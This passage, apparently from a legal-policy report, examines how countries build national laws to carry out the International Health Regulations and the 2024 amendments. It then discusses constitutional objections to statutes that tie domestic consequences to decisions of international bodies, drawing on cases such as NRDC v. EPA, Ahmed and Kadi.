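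That condition left the Varna court with the hardest part of the dispute. The size of the cost would be relevant, and so would the company's chance of delegating at a fair price, because a cement maker that can pay a stockholding body to keep the fuel is much better off than one that has to find tanks. German law avoids most of this conflict because only companies that make or import the listed fuels must join EBV, and they pay by the tonne instead of storing fuel themselves.

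## National laws behind the International Health Regulations, 2005 to 2026

Like the EU's oil directives, the IHR leave each government to find the legal means to carry them out. The European Commission can sue a government that fails to do so, but the World Health Organization (WHO) cannot take a country to court over a missing statute, so it relies on reports, visits and advice. The IHR now have 197 states parties, and the national laws used to carry them out range from detailed epidemic codes to colonial acts a few sections long.

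### How a state becomes bound

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopts the regulations and any amendments. Under WHO's constitution, these bind every member after a notice period unless the member rejects them or enters a reservation, which excludes or alters particular provisions for that member. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, contrasts this with the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

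An IHR duty takes effect on a fixed date, whether or not a parliament has acted. With oil, by contrast, the United States Congress passed EPCA before the government consented to the treaty. A state that cannot adjust its laws to the IHR in time may declare what remains to be done, and it then has up to 12 more months.

### The powers that officials need

WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists countries' main duties, which include maintaining surveillance, notifying WHO of events that may spread across borders, and verifying reports that WHO picks up from unofficial sources. Each duty depends on people whom the regulations do not bind directly.

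| Duty under the IHR | What national law has to provide |
|---|---|
| Detect outbreaks | A duty on doctors and laboratories to report, and on local offices to pass the reports on |
| Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event | An office entitled to collect the data and send it abroad |
| Reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about a suspected event | A right for that office to demand facts from hospitals and regional governments |
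| Examine, isolate or quarantine travellers where necessary | A power to detain, with limits and a way to contest the order |
| Control disease at ports and airports | Powers to inspect, disinfect and delay ships, aircraft and cargo |
| Avoid needless restrictions on travel and trade | A power to withdraw a measure that goes too far, including one that a region has imposed |

Under the IHR, a traveller must normally consent to an examination or vaccination. If there is evidence of an imminent risk to public health, officials may compel the traveller to undergo either, but only in accordance with their own country's law.

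The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO runs from the national assessment, not from the first patient. Suppose a clinic sees five unexplained cases of pneumonia on March 1 and no rule obliges the district to report them. The ministry learns of them on March 15, assesses the cluster the next day and tells WHO on March 17. It has met the deadline, even though sixteen days have passed since the clinic saw the cases. The separate duty to assess urgent reports within 48 hours doesn't prevent this delay, because it begins only when a report reaches the national level.

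States' replies to WHO's enquiries give a better measure of speed. In 2025 WHO sent states 255 requests to verify events and received replies to 61 percent within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*. About 100 requests therefore received a late reply or none. WHO's report gave no reasons, so it does not show how many delays came from missing legal powers, understaffed offices or governments concealing information.

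The duty to avoid excessive restrictions is unusual among emergency commitments because it limits what a government does to protect itself. A state may go further than WHO recommends, but the measure needs a scientific basis and must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative would. A state that refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain why. A statute that only lets a minister close the border does not help the country meet these requirements.

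### Self-reports and outside evaluations

Every state party must report each year on its ability to carry out the IHR. Officials do this through a questionnaire called SPAR, rating their own country on five levels worth 20 to 100 points. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition (IHR SPAR 2021- )* lists 15 capacities, beginning with policy, legal and normative instruments. For 2025, 191 of the 197 states reported.

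A joint external evaluation is voluntary. The country first rates itself, and then a team of outside experts visits, examines the evidence and agrees on scores with the country's officials. Legal instruments average 42 percent globally in WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, updated in May 2025, compared with 64 percent for surveillance and 69 percent for immunization. Of the 19 areas, only biosafety, at 40 percent, and chemical emergencies, at 41 percent, score lower than legal instruments.

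States score higher in their own reports than in evaluations. The global average of the 2024 self-reports is 64 percent, while the simple average of the 19 evaluated areas is about 48 percent. The 16-point gap does not measure exaggeration, because the two figures cover different sets of countries, years and questions.

In the country reports for 2024, WHO puts the average for Europe at 74. The figures are 66 for both South-East Asia and the Western Pacific, and 64 for the Americas. These regional averages combine all capacities. A region's laws may be much better or worse than its average, as they are in some countries:

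| Country, self-report for 2024 | Legal instruments | Financing | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Thailand | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Moldova | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Cameroon | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Chile reports that its laws are complete but its funding is lacking, so the combined figure alone makes its laws look mediocre. *Strengths and weaknesses in the implementation of the IHR (2005)* (Vasic, Karadzic and colleagues, 2022) also combines law and financing in its analysis of the 2019 self-reports of 15 mostly poorer European countries. "Legislation and financing" was their strongest capacity, at 78 percent, compared with 69 percent overall. Outside evaluators, who assessed a wider group of countries, ranked law near the bottom.

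Some of the gap between self-reported scores and evaluators' scores can arise without dishonesty. An official can easily confirm that an epidemic act exists, whereas an evaluator may ask whether the act covers radiation accidents or lets the health ministry obtain data from the agriculture ministry. Self-reports are useful for following one country from year to year, and a government that gives itself 20 on law is probably telling the truth. A score of 100 is much weaker evidence because it records what officials believe about their statutes, often before any court has ruled on them.

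### Where national laws fall short

Studies of the laws themselves have been less favourable than the self-reports. *Pandemic influenza control in Europe* (2010) presented a three-year study of whether public health laws in the EU, Croatia, Turkey, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway were fit for purpose. It reported that the laws were incoherent enough to constrain pandemic control. *National public health law* (2016) argued that the most pressing legal need was at the national level, since many countries had outdated laws or lacked the basic ones needed to comply with the IHR. It added that outsiders often could not find a country's health laws, which makes any score hard to check.

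India entered the COVID-19 pandemic with the Epidemic Diseases Act of 1897, which the colonial government had passed to fight plague in Bombay. The act, only a few short sections long, did not define a dangerous epidemic disease, created no surveillance system and gave the central government little power beyond inspecting ships and travellers at ports. The government instead used a 2005 disaster law to impose the national lockdown of March 2020. In 2024 India's Law Commission recommended that parliament thoroughly amend the old act or replace it.

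Canada had modern statutes, but federal law placed no general duty on the provinces to report cases to Ottawa, even though the federal government must notify WHO. The provinces shared data under agreements, and in March 2021 the Auditor General found that long-known problems with this sharing were still unresolved when COVID-19 arrived. Canada gave itself an overall score of 96 for 2024, so a country can score very high despite a history of problems where the IHR depend on lower levels of government.

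The difficulty in the United States is that authority is divided between the federal government and the states. The federal government can quarantine people arriving from abroad or moving between states, while the states hold most of the power over people who stay within their borders. When the United States accepted the 2005 regulations, it therefore entered a reservation saying that it would carry out its duties consistently with its federal system. In August 2021, the Supreme Court clarified the limits of federal power when it ended an eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed to slow the spread of COVID-19, because the statute the agency relied on dealt with measures such as inspection and fumigation.

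Each state must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Nigeria's is its Centre for Disease Control, which began work in 2011 but had no founding statute until November 2018. Until then, it could ask state governments and hospitals for information but had no act of its own to cite if they declined. This lack of legal footing was common enough that in 2021 the committee reviewing how the IHR had worked during COVID-19 recommended that states pass laws authorising their focal points to do their job.

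### Did weak laws mean weak responses?

There is little evidence that countries with poor laws did worse in 2020, as these defects would suggest. Early in the pandemic, Kandel and colleagues analysed self-reports from 182 countries and judged that about half were operationally ready (summarised in *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics*). Many of those countries then had terrible years. In October 2019, a separate index of health security had ranked the United States first and Britain second. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's members, concluded that such measures had failed to predict how countries would fare.

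Spain had the highest overall score, 84 percent, among the 15 countries that Vasic and colleagues studied, but a few months later it had one of the highest death rates in Europe. Spain was also less prepared legally than its score suggested. The government confined people to their homes under a "state of alarm", and in July 2021 the Constitutional Court held, by six votes to five, that such a severe restriction required a "state of exception", which parliament must authorize in advance. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which scored lowest, at 33 percent, also ended the pandemic with one of the highest reported death rates in the world.

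New Zealand's lockdown had a legal defect much like Spain's, but New Zealand, unlike Spain, stopped its first outbreak. It had already done so when its High Court ruled in August 2020 that the instruction to stay at home, though justified, had no basis in law for the first nine days of the lockdown. Nigeria also contained Ebola in 2014, with 20 cases and eight deaths, although its disease agency did not yet have a statute.

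Britain had the legal power to impose a lockdown but was slow to use it. A 1984 act, overhauled by Parliament in 2008 partly because of the IHR, let ministers impose restrictions by regulation. They announced a lockdown on March 23, 2020, and the regulations for England took effect three days later, so the law accounted for at most three days of the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000.

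China also had relevant laws but responded slowly. Since 2004, its hospitals had been able to report infectious diseases online directly to the national level. WHO nevertheless learned of the Wuhan cluster from public sources on December 31, 2019. It asked China for verification on January 1 and received the information on January 3, later than the IHR allow.

Law still matters, and a crude comparison of legal scores and death rates could miss a real effect, because deaths also depend on the age of the population, how early the virus arrived and how honestly a country counts them. The New Zealand and Nigerian cases are also unusual in that most people did as officials asked. A legal power matters most when someone refuses, or when an official won't act without it. But the experience of 2020 rules out using a legal score as a forecast. It is better to treat legal power as something a government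 needs to compel people, and to assess separately whether its leaders are likely to use that power in time.

### What the 2024 amendments require at home

The World Health Assembly responded to the pandemic on June 1, 2024, by adopting *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), a resolution that amended the Regulations. Several of the changes concern WHO itself. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, and WHO must do more to help countries obtain vaccines and other health products.

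The main change for national law is in Article 4, which requires each state to designate or establish a National IHR Authority to coordinate the work across government, alongside the focal point that communicates with WHO. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, states must take steps to do this, including by adjusting their legislative or administrative arrangements "as appropriate". A country whose health minister can already give orders to other agencies might need only a decree, while one in Nigeria's position before 2018 would need a statute. Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO’s International Health Regulations* lists weak cooperation between sectors and poor access to information systems among the obstacles the amendments were meant to remove.

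"As appropriate" leaves the choice to each government, which made the text easier to accept but will also make it harder to prove that a state has failed to comply. A state can name an authority in a letter to WHO without giving it power over anyone. States in WHO's Western Pacific region have agreed to a plan that, according to the Pacific news service PINA, includes adjusting national legislation as well as designating the authorities.

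WHO formally notified states of the amendments on September 19, 2024. Under rules adopted in 2022, states had ten months to object, and the amendments took effect after twelve months, on September 19, 2025. The four states that had rejected the 2022 rules (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) kept the older periods of 18 months to object and 24 months before the amendments took effect.

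Ten months is little time for a country that must pass legislation. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had used the whole period for a domestic review, and it accepted the amendments. Germany needed an act of parliament. Its cabinet adopted the bill on July 16, 2025, three days before the deadline, and the legislature still had to consider it, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

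New Zealand rejected the amendments in 2026. The health minister, Simeon Brown, said the country had not completed the necessary domestic processes, while the foreign minister, Winston Peters, presented the decision to his party's supporters as a fight on their behalf. McLennan (2026), in *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, points out that the government had had two years to complete those processes, and that the two ministers decided without asking cabinet. Slovakia's government agreed to reject the amendments in March 2026, citing possible conflicts with human rights and the constitution and the opinions of several law faculties. TASR's *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision* (2026) reports that the government had considered three alternatives, including a declaration that would have postponed the amendments by 12 months, the obvious choice for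 a government whose only problem was unfinished legislation.

### The American rejection

The United States rejected the amendments on July 18, 2025, a day before its deadline. It and forty other states had proposed revising the IHR, and it endorsed the result in 2024, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* records. Between the endorsement and the rejection, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and gave notice that the country would leave WHO. The amendments would have bound the United States even if it left, according to a joint statement by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, published by the health department, HHS.

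Kennedy and Rubio objected that the amendments were drafted without adequate public input, used vague terms and expanded WHO's role in emergencies. They also said the changes did nothing about political influence on WHO, notably China's, would compel countries to adopt digital health documents, and threatened free speech, privacy and American control of health policy. The accompanying press release, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), went further, claiming that the amendments would let WHO order "global lockdowns" and travel restrictions.

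The claim that the amendments make the Director-General's recommendations binding is wrong. The German health ministry states that they are still non-binding. Some early proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation, but negotiators dropped them. The claim about digital documents is overstated, since the ministry describes digital certificates as a possibility. South Centre called the rejections of the amendments misguided, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn replied that nothing in the text overrides national sovereignty.

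The complaint about speech is stronger. The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations* quotes Kennedy as saying that the amendments opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". The amendments do add handling misinformation to the capacities that states should develop. A government could meet that duty by publishing good advice, or it could use the duty as an excuse to punish critics. The IHR do not require governments to punish critics, and an American government that tried would face a First Amendment obstacle. But the worry is reasonable in countries with weaker courts.

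A fair objection to the opt-out rule is that it can bypass legislatures. But most IHR duties need national law before they affect anyone at home, so parliaments still get a say. That protection is weaker where a statute already attaches consequences to WHO's decisions, and opponents have challenged some such statutes in court.

The United States' rejection of the IHR amendments changed no American statute. Federal quarantine powers still rest on the Public Health Service Act, and the states kept their own. A 2026 count in WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* still lists the country as a party to the earlier version of the IHR, which already contained the 24-hour duty to notify. The United States mainly avoided the new National IHR Authority and the commitments on health products.

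### The position in late 2026

By WHO's count, the 2024 amendments are in force for 184 of 197 states. The other 13 are the United States, the four states with longer deadlines, and Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy and the Philippines. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection and accepted the amendments, as a state may do at any time. Some of the governments on the list oppose the amendments, while others may just need longer to finish their procedures. Ramakrishnan notes that WHO's reports do not explain the reasons.

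A new committee of all the states bound by the amendments held its first meeting from August 31 to September 2, 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, report that the committee's draft terms of reference cover the legal instruments that empower national authorities, which states would discuss through "collaboration and peer-learning". They criticise the draft for giving states no oversight of WHO's own duties, such as helping countries obtain medicines. Under the draft, a government that has passed no law would face only a discussion with its peers.

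In May 2026 the United States missed the World Health Assembly for the first time, and the same meeting had Argentina's withdrawal from WHO on its agenda, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. In October the UN adopted a declaration on pandemics with the support of 153 countries. The United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). All three are also outside the 2024 amendments.

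## Constitutional objections to laws that follow an international body's decisions

WHO's recommendations are not binding, but opponents of the 2024 health amendments feared that WHO would gain power inside their countries. That fear has a stronger basis when a national law attaches legal consequences to an international body's decisions. Such laws save time because officials can act on a decision without going back to parliament, but they can conflict with a constitution in three ways. The legislature may have given lawmaking power to a body it does not control. The executive may have gained a power through an international agreement that it could not have enacted at home. And people whose money or movement the state restricts may be unable to get a court hearing.

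Litigants often treat these objections as one, but resolving one can leave the others unresolved. For example, a vote in parliament doesn't help someone who was put on a sanctions list by mistake.

### Fixed and moving references

A statute can adopt an international text as it stood on a stated date (a fixed reference) or follow whatever the international body later decides (a moving reference). EPCA uses a fixed reference to define the oil treaty as the agreement signed in 1974. It uses a moving reference in its antitrust defense, which, as currently codified, extends to emergency measures "adopted by the Governing Board" of the IEA for coordinated stock releases. Congress added that wording in 1998.

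A moving reference keeps the law current, but it means the legislature has approved rules it has not seen. A fixed reference avoids this problem by keeping the legislature in control, but it goes out of date. The 1998 wording raises only a mild objection because it only protects companies that volunteer. A moving reference that created crimes or took property would be much more open to constitutional challenge.

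It also matters how much of a law depends on something outside the legislature. In some laws, the legislature writes the rule and an outside event determines only when it applies. American courts have accepted this since 1813, when the Supreme Court, in the case of the cargo ship *Aurora*, upheld a ban on British goods that Congress had made to depend on a presidential proclamation about French conduct. Other laws let an outside body decide what they require as well as when they apply, for example by listing the people whose bank accounts must be frozen.

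### A pesticide and the meetings of 189 countries

American judges came closest to ruling on delegation to an international body in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil and that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting that layer, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on at their meetings.

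The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. In March 2004 the parties allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that a country should allow new production only if it had taken all feasible steps to reduce use and existing stocks could not meet the need. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amount, although the American stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole year's allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the law.

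The court held that the decisions "are not 'law'" and that federal courts could not enforce them. If the decisions had the force of a statute, it reasoned, then either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body or it had allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional questions, so the court chose a reading of the statute that avoided those questions. It treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. It gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose parties later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and thought nobody would say that the meeting had changed American law.

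The treaty's wording also supported this conclusion, since it committed the parties only to agree on critical uses later, which the court called an "agreement to agree". In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards relied on this point and described the holding as "precise and limited". Others thought the ruling had wider significance. A week after the decision, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described a lively debate among lawyers over the passage on delegation.

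The narrower reading is better because the court decided only what Congress had done, without ruling on what Congress could do. The court also left officials free to follow an international decision wherever a statute gives them a choice. The EPA could have chosen to follow the conditions on stocks, but NRDC lost because it wanted a court to force the agency to follow them.

The case did not decide whether an "adjustment" to the treaty can bind American companies. The treaty's parties can use adjustments to tighten the phase-out schedules without a formal amendment that each country must ratify. The Clean Air Act defines the treaty to include adjustments, so later ones could place stricter limits on chemical producers. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the judges did not have to rule on the question, but their reasoning casts doubt on whether adjustments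 can bind companies. For methyl bromide, Congress had reduced the constitutional risk by telling the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998.

### Power gained by agreeing abroad

Edwards wrote in 2006 that the Supreme Court had not settled whether an international court's judgment takes effect inside the United States. *Medellin v. Texas*, the death-row case, largely settled the question two years later, by six votes to three. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions, and Chief Justice John Roberts read the phrase as a promise that governments would take action later. If a country does not comply, the Charter's remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Automatic enforcement by American judges would have taken away the political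 choice of whether to comply, which the veto preserved.

President Bush's memorandum failed because a president cannot carry out a treaty by making the domestic law that the treaty left to Congress. Otherwise a president could gain power over state courts by entering an international agreement or losing a case under one. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority had put too much weight on the treaty's wording and had left many American promises in doubt. His worry was justified in this case, since Congress passed no law and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

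An agreement can lawfully enlarge a government's powers if the legislature takes part. In 1913 Congress passed an act to protect migratory birds, and lower courts held that it intruded on the states' powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain about birds that crossed the Canadian border. Congress passed a new act to carry out the treaty, and the Supreme Court upheld that act in 1920. The President had the Senate's consent to the treaty, and both houses had passed the statute.

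In the British case *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the government had stretched a power that Parliament had given it. Under the United Nations Act 1946, ministers can make orders that are "necessary or expedient" for applying certain Security Council measures. They must lay the orders before Parliament, but Parliament does not have to vote on them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council told states to freeze the funds of people who commit or facilitate terrorism. Britain's 2006 order went further and let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement. Three men whose assets it had frozen challenged the order. They needed official permission for almost any payment, and Lord Hope described people in their position as "effectively prisoners of the state".

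The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed that order. The Security Council had not mentioned suspicion, and general words such as "expedient" did not allow ministers to override basic rights without Parliament's clear approval. The judges refused to delay the effect of their ruling, but two weeks later Parliament passed an act that restored the freezes until the end of the year. In Britain, a clear statute usually ends this kind of objection, but in the United States it may not, because the Constitution also limits what Congress can delegate.

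### Names on a list

Another man in the *Ahmed* case, known as G, was on the Security Council's list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. A second British order automatically froze the assets of everyone on that list. G could not usefully ask a British court to review the freeze, because the Treasury had made no decision for the court to review. Nor could he sue the UN committee that had listed him. Britain had asked the committee to list him, so ministers had helped bring about the international decision they then said they had to obey.

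The court quashed this part of the order too, by six votes to one, because it deprived G of an effective judicial remedy. Lord Brown dissented, arguing that the order did exactly what the Security Council required, which was the purpose of the 1946 act. His argument is strong, because a government that freezes only the accounts it is convinced should be frozen is not carrying out a binding list. But Parliament in 1946 was thinking mainly of measures against states, and it is hard to infer from the act's general words that Parliament meant to let a committee in New York cut off a London resident's access to money with no hearing anywhere.

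The EU's highest court had faced the same problem in *Kadi* (2008). The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the UN list in October 2001, and an EU regulation froze his assets in Europe. Nobody told him what the evidence was. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005, reasoning that fully reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it had almost no power to do.

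The Court of Justice disagreed. It said that it was reviewing an EU regulation, and that no international agreement could remove the basic rights on which EU law rests. It held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, and had restricted his property without giving him a chance to put his case. The Court accepted that a freeze must come as a surprise to work, so officials can act first, but they must give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The Court also kept the regulation in force against Kadi for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its procedure before he could move his money.

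Review can also be slow, as it was in Kadi's case. The EU gave him a short summary of reasons in late 2008 and froze his assets again. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals against the 2010 ruling. Meanwhile, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, which was a real improvement, though the ombudsperson was not a court.

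### Why laws on UN sanctions survive

Many countries still have laws that closely follow the Security Council's decisions. In the United States, the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the President restrict trade, transport and communications with foreign countries and their nationals when the Council calls for such measures. This moving reference has lasted for more than eighty years, even though Congress could not know in 1945 which countries the Council would choose.

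Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act is easier to defend than a law that simply adopted the Security Council's decisions. It says the President "may" act, so no one has to obey a Council decision under the Act until an American official chooses to apply it. The power covers dealings with foreign countries, a field in which courts allow Congress to give the President wide discretion. Congress wrote the criminal penalties itself. The United States can also veto the Council decisions that trigger the power, which it cannot do in most other international bodies.

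Congress can also reverse a commitment to follow an international body's decisions. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, even though the Security Council had banned trade with the country's white minority government. Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the imports. Edwards's opinion in the methyl bromide case quotes that ruling: "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so". Congress's decision broke the United States' international obligation, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress had surrendered control to the Council.

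Britain's 1946 act also survived, because the judges in *Ahmed* quashed only orders made under it. In the Netherlands, Article 92 of the constitution allows a treaty to give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions. This helps explain why the Dutch oil act could make emergency powers available on the basis of an IEA decision, without a separate national finding. A Dutch company could still complain that it had no chance to be heard, particularly when EU law applies, as it did to Kadi.

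### Texas and the World Health Organization

In January 2017 the US health department (HHS) defined "public health emergency" for its rules on quarantine between states. The definition matters most for people who carry a disease but cannot yet pass it on, because federal law allows their detention only if the disease would be likely to cause such an emergency. The complaint published by the Texas Attorney General lists five alternative definitions. Two depend on American officials, and the other three apply when a country has notified WHO of a disease event, when WHO's Director-General has declared an international emergency, or when the Director-General has issued recommendations.

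Fifteen state attorneys general asked HHS in July 2022 to delete the references to WHO. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking* argued that HHS had unlawfully let WHO decide when the government could use emergency health powers. HHS refused, saying that it would keep making its own decisions about quarantine and that the public could see from the references what the department might consider. Texas and Oklahoma then went to court.

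Judge Terry Means of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed *State of Texas v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* on August 18, 2023, without ruling on the constitutional question, because the states had not shown a concrete injury. He accepted that, under the rule, WHO alone could determine that an emergency existed. But that determination does not put anyone in quarantine, because a federal official must still decide to use the power. The government had never relied solely on the WHO definitions, and the states could not show that it was likely to. NRDC had been able to show an injury in the methyl bromide case because the EPA's rule was already in use, and statistics suggested that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

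The dismissal leaves the states free to sue again if the government ever detains someone based on a WHO declaration alone. HHS would have a good defense on the merits, because its own officials make the decision. That defense also makes the WHO references look unnecessary. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention can declare an emergency under the first definition, so the government would lose very little by deleting the other three.

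Another American rule, on travellers arriving from abroad, uses a moving reference carelessly. It defines the International Health Regulations as the 2005 text "as may be further amended", according to the copy that CustomsMobile, a website for importers, last checked in February 2026. The definition is subject to the United States' reservation and understandings, but it does not mention amendments that the country has refused. Read literally, it covers the 2024 amendments, which the United States rejected. A court would probably limit the definition to amendments that bind the country, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding a few words to say so.

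### Delegation after *Consumers' Research*

American courts still tend to uphold statutes that delegate power broadly. The main recent authority is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund, at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter (25.2 percent in early 2022). A private non-profit company prepares the estimates behind the rate. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the agency, which had then passed it on to the company. An appeals court had ruled that the two steps together were unconstitutional.

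The justices reversed that decision by six votes to three. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. The statute met this test because it told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for defined services and beneficiaries, which set both a minimum and a maximum. The Court also upheld the private company's role because the FCC had final authority. The company's figures had no effect until the FCC approved them, and that was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was.

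An international organisation does not fit neatly into either part of this law. It is not an agency of the American government, so the usual test does not obviously apply, but it is not a private business either. A court would most naturally borrow the reasoning about private bodies, in which case a rule that the President or a department must approve would have a good chance of being upheld, even if approval were nearly automatic. A respectable argument against this draws on a 1936 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their rivals, because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the companies they regulated. A foreign government with its own oil industry to protect may also be a rival. This objection is strongest when the outside body's decision binds companies directly, and weaker when an American official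 can refuse it.

Government review of an outside body's decisions may not satisfy the Constitution if it comes only after the body has acted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a dispute over a private authority that polices American horse racing. The authority can investigate, impose fines and sue, while the Federal Trade Commission can reverse a penalty only after it is imposed. One federal appeals court held this unconstitutional because the private body was in charge of enforcement. Another upheld the law, at least against a challenge to the whole statute, partly because the commission could write rules requiring the authority to ask permission first. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026. A treaty secretariat that could fine a refinery on its own authority would face the same objection, along with the constitutional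 rule that people who exercise significant federal power must be properly appointed officers. A secretariat that reports violations to a federal department, which then decides whether to prosecute, would avoid most of these problems.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in 2025, added that limits on delegation have "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign affairs. He noted that the Court had never applied its major questions doctrine in those areas. Under that doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency has power over matters of great economic or political importance. It is unclear how far this would help a president who orders a company in Ohio to act because of an agreement reached in Paris, since the order is domestic regulation even though the agreement is foreign policy.

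The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) gives presidents a reason for caution. President Trump had imposed tariffs, partly in response to drug trafficking, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the general statute for foreign emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). The justices divided over the major questions doctrine, and the law professor Ronald Levin thinks the doctrine now looks weaker (*The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). That may make emergency orders under other statutes easier to defend, but not when the statute, on an ordinary reading, leaves out the power in question.

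### What the usual safeguards can do

Requiring a finding by a national official is the simplest safeguard against the objection that a law delegates power to an international body. EPCA requires such a finding for compulsory oil-sharing. After *Consumers' Research*, the finding need not involve much independent work, so it can be made quickly. The drawback is that the official may refuse to make it, so other countries cannot be sure of the outcome. A finding also does little to address the objection that the executive has too much power. In *Ahmed*, the three men complained precisely that the Treasury had made its own judgment about them.

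Letting legislators object within a set period addresses that problem better, but American law restricts how Congress can do it. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge allowed him to stay because deportation would cause extreme hardship. Immigration law let either house of Congress cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled his and five others. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that cancelling the decision changed a person's legal rights, so both houses had to pass the measure and the President had to have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that Congress had put similar vetoes in nearly 200 laws because they let it delegate broad powers while keeping control over them.

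Congress adapted EPCA to the ruling in 1985. Plans that protect companies' changes to their own schedules are subject to a 90-day wait, during which Congress can block a plan by passing a joint resolution that becomes law in the usual way. The statute limits debate and lets members force the resolution out of committee after 20 days, so opponents can get a vote. But the President can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a plan that the President's administration proposed.

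The delay is a serious problem in an emergency. Ninety days of session can take far longer on the calendar because long recesses do not count, while the oil treaty allows only about 23 days between a finding and action. An objection period of 90 session days therefore suits plans that officials prepare in advance. It is better for an emergency order to take effect at once and expire unless the legislature extends it. Under British public health law, for example, ministers can make urgent regulations immediately, but they lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. An American law could contain a similar expiry rule without violating *Chadha*, because Congress would have enacted the end date along with the power.

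A fixed annex to the statute, listing the duties companies may face, answers the delegation objection most completely. Legislators see every rule before they approve it, and companies can prepare to comply. But the annex would go out of date, as EPCA's 1974 definition has. A compromise is to fix only the outer limits, as Congress did when it made the 1998 schedule the strictest that the EPA could impose on methyl bromide. An oil law could let the international body choose any cut in consumption up to 10 percent and require a new statute for anything larger. That ceiling is hard to choose, because a low one may be too small for the worst emergency, while a high one gives the outside body much of the discretion that the annex was meant to remove.

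None of these safeguards gives an affected person a hearing. *Kadi* suggests a workable sequence in which the government acts and promptly gives its reasons, and a court then examines the evidence. The court needs the power to lift the measure for one person without suspending it for everyone. It also needs a deadline, because a correct ruling after several years is of little use to a business that has already closed. Judges may also have to see confidential information from foreign governments, which may be reluctant to supply it if a court might disclose it.

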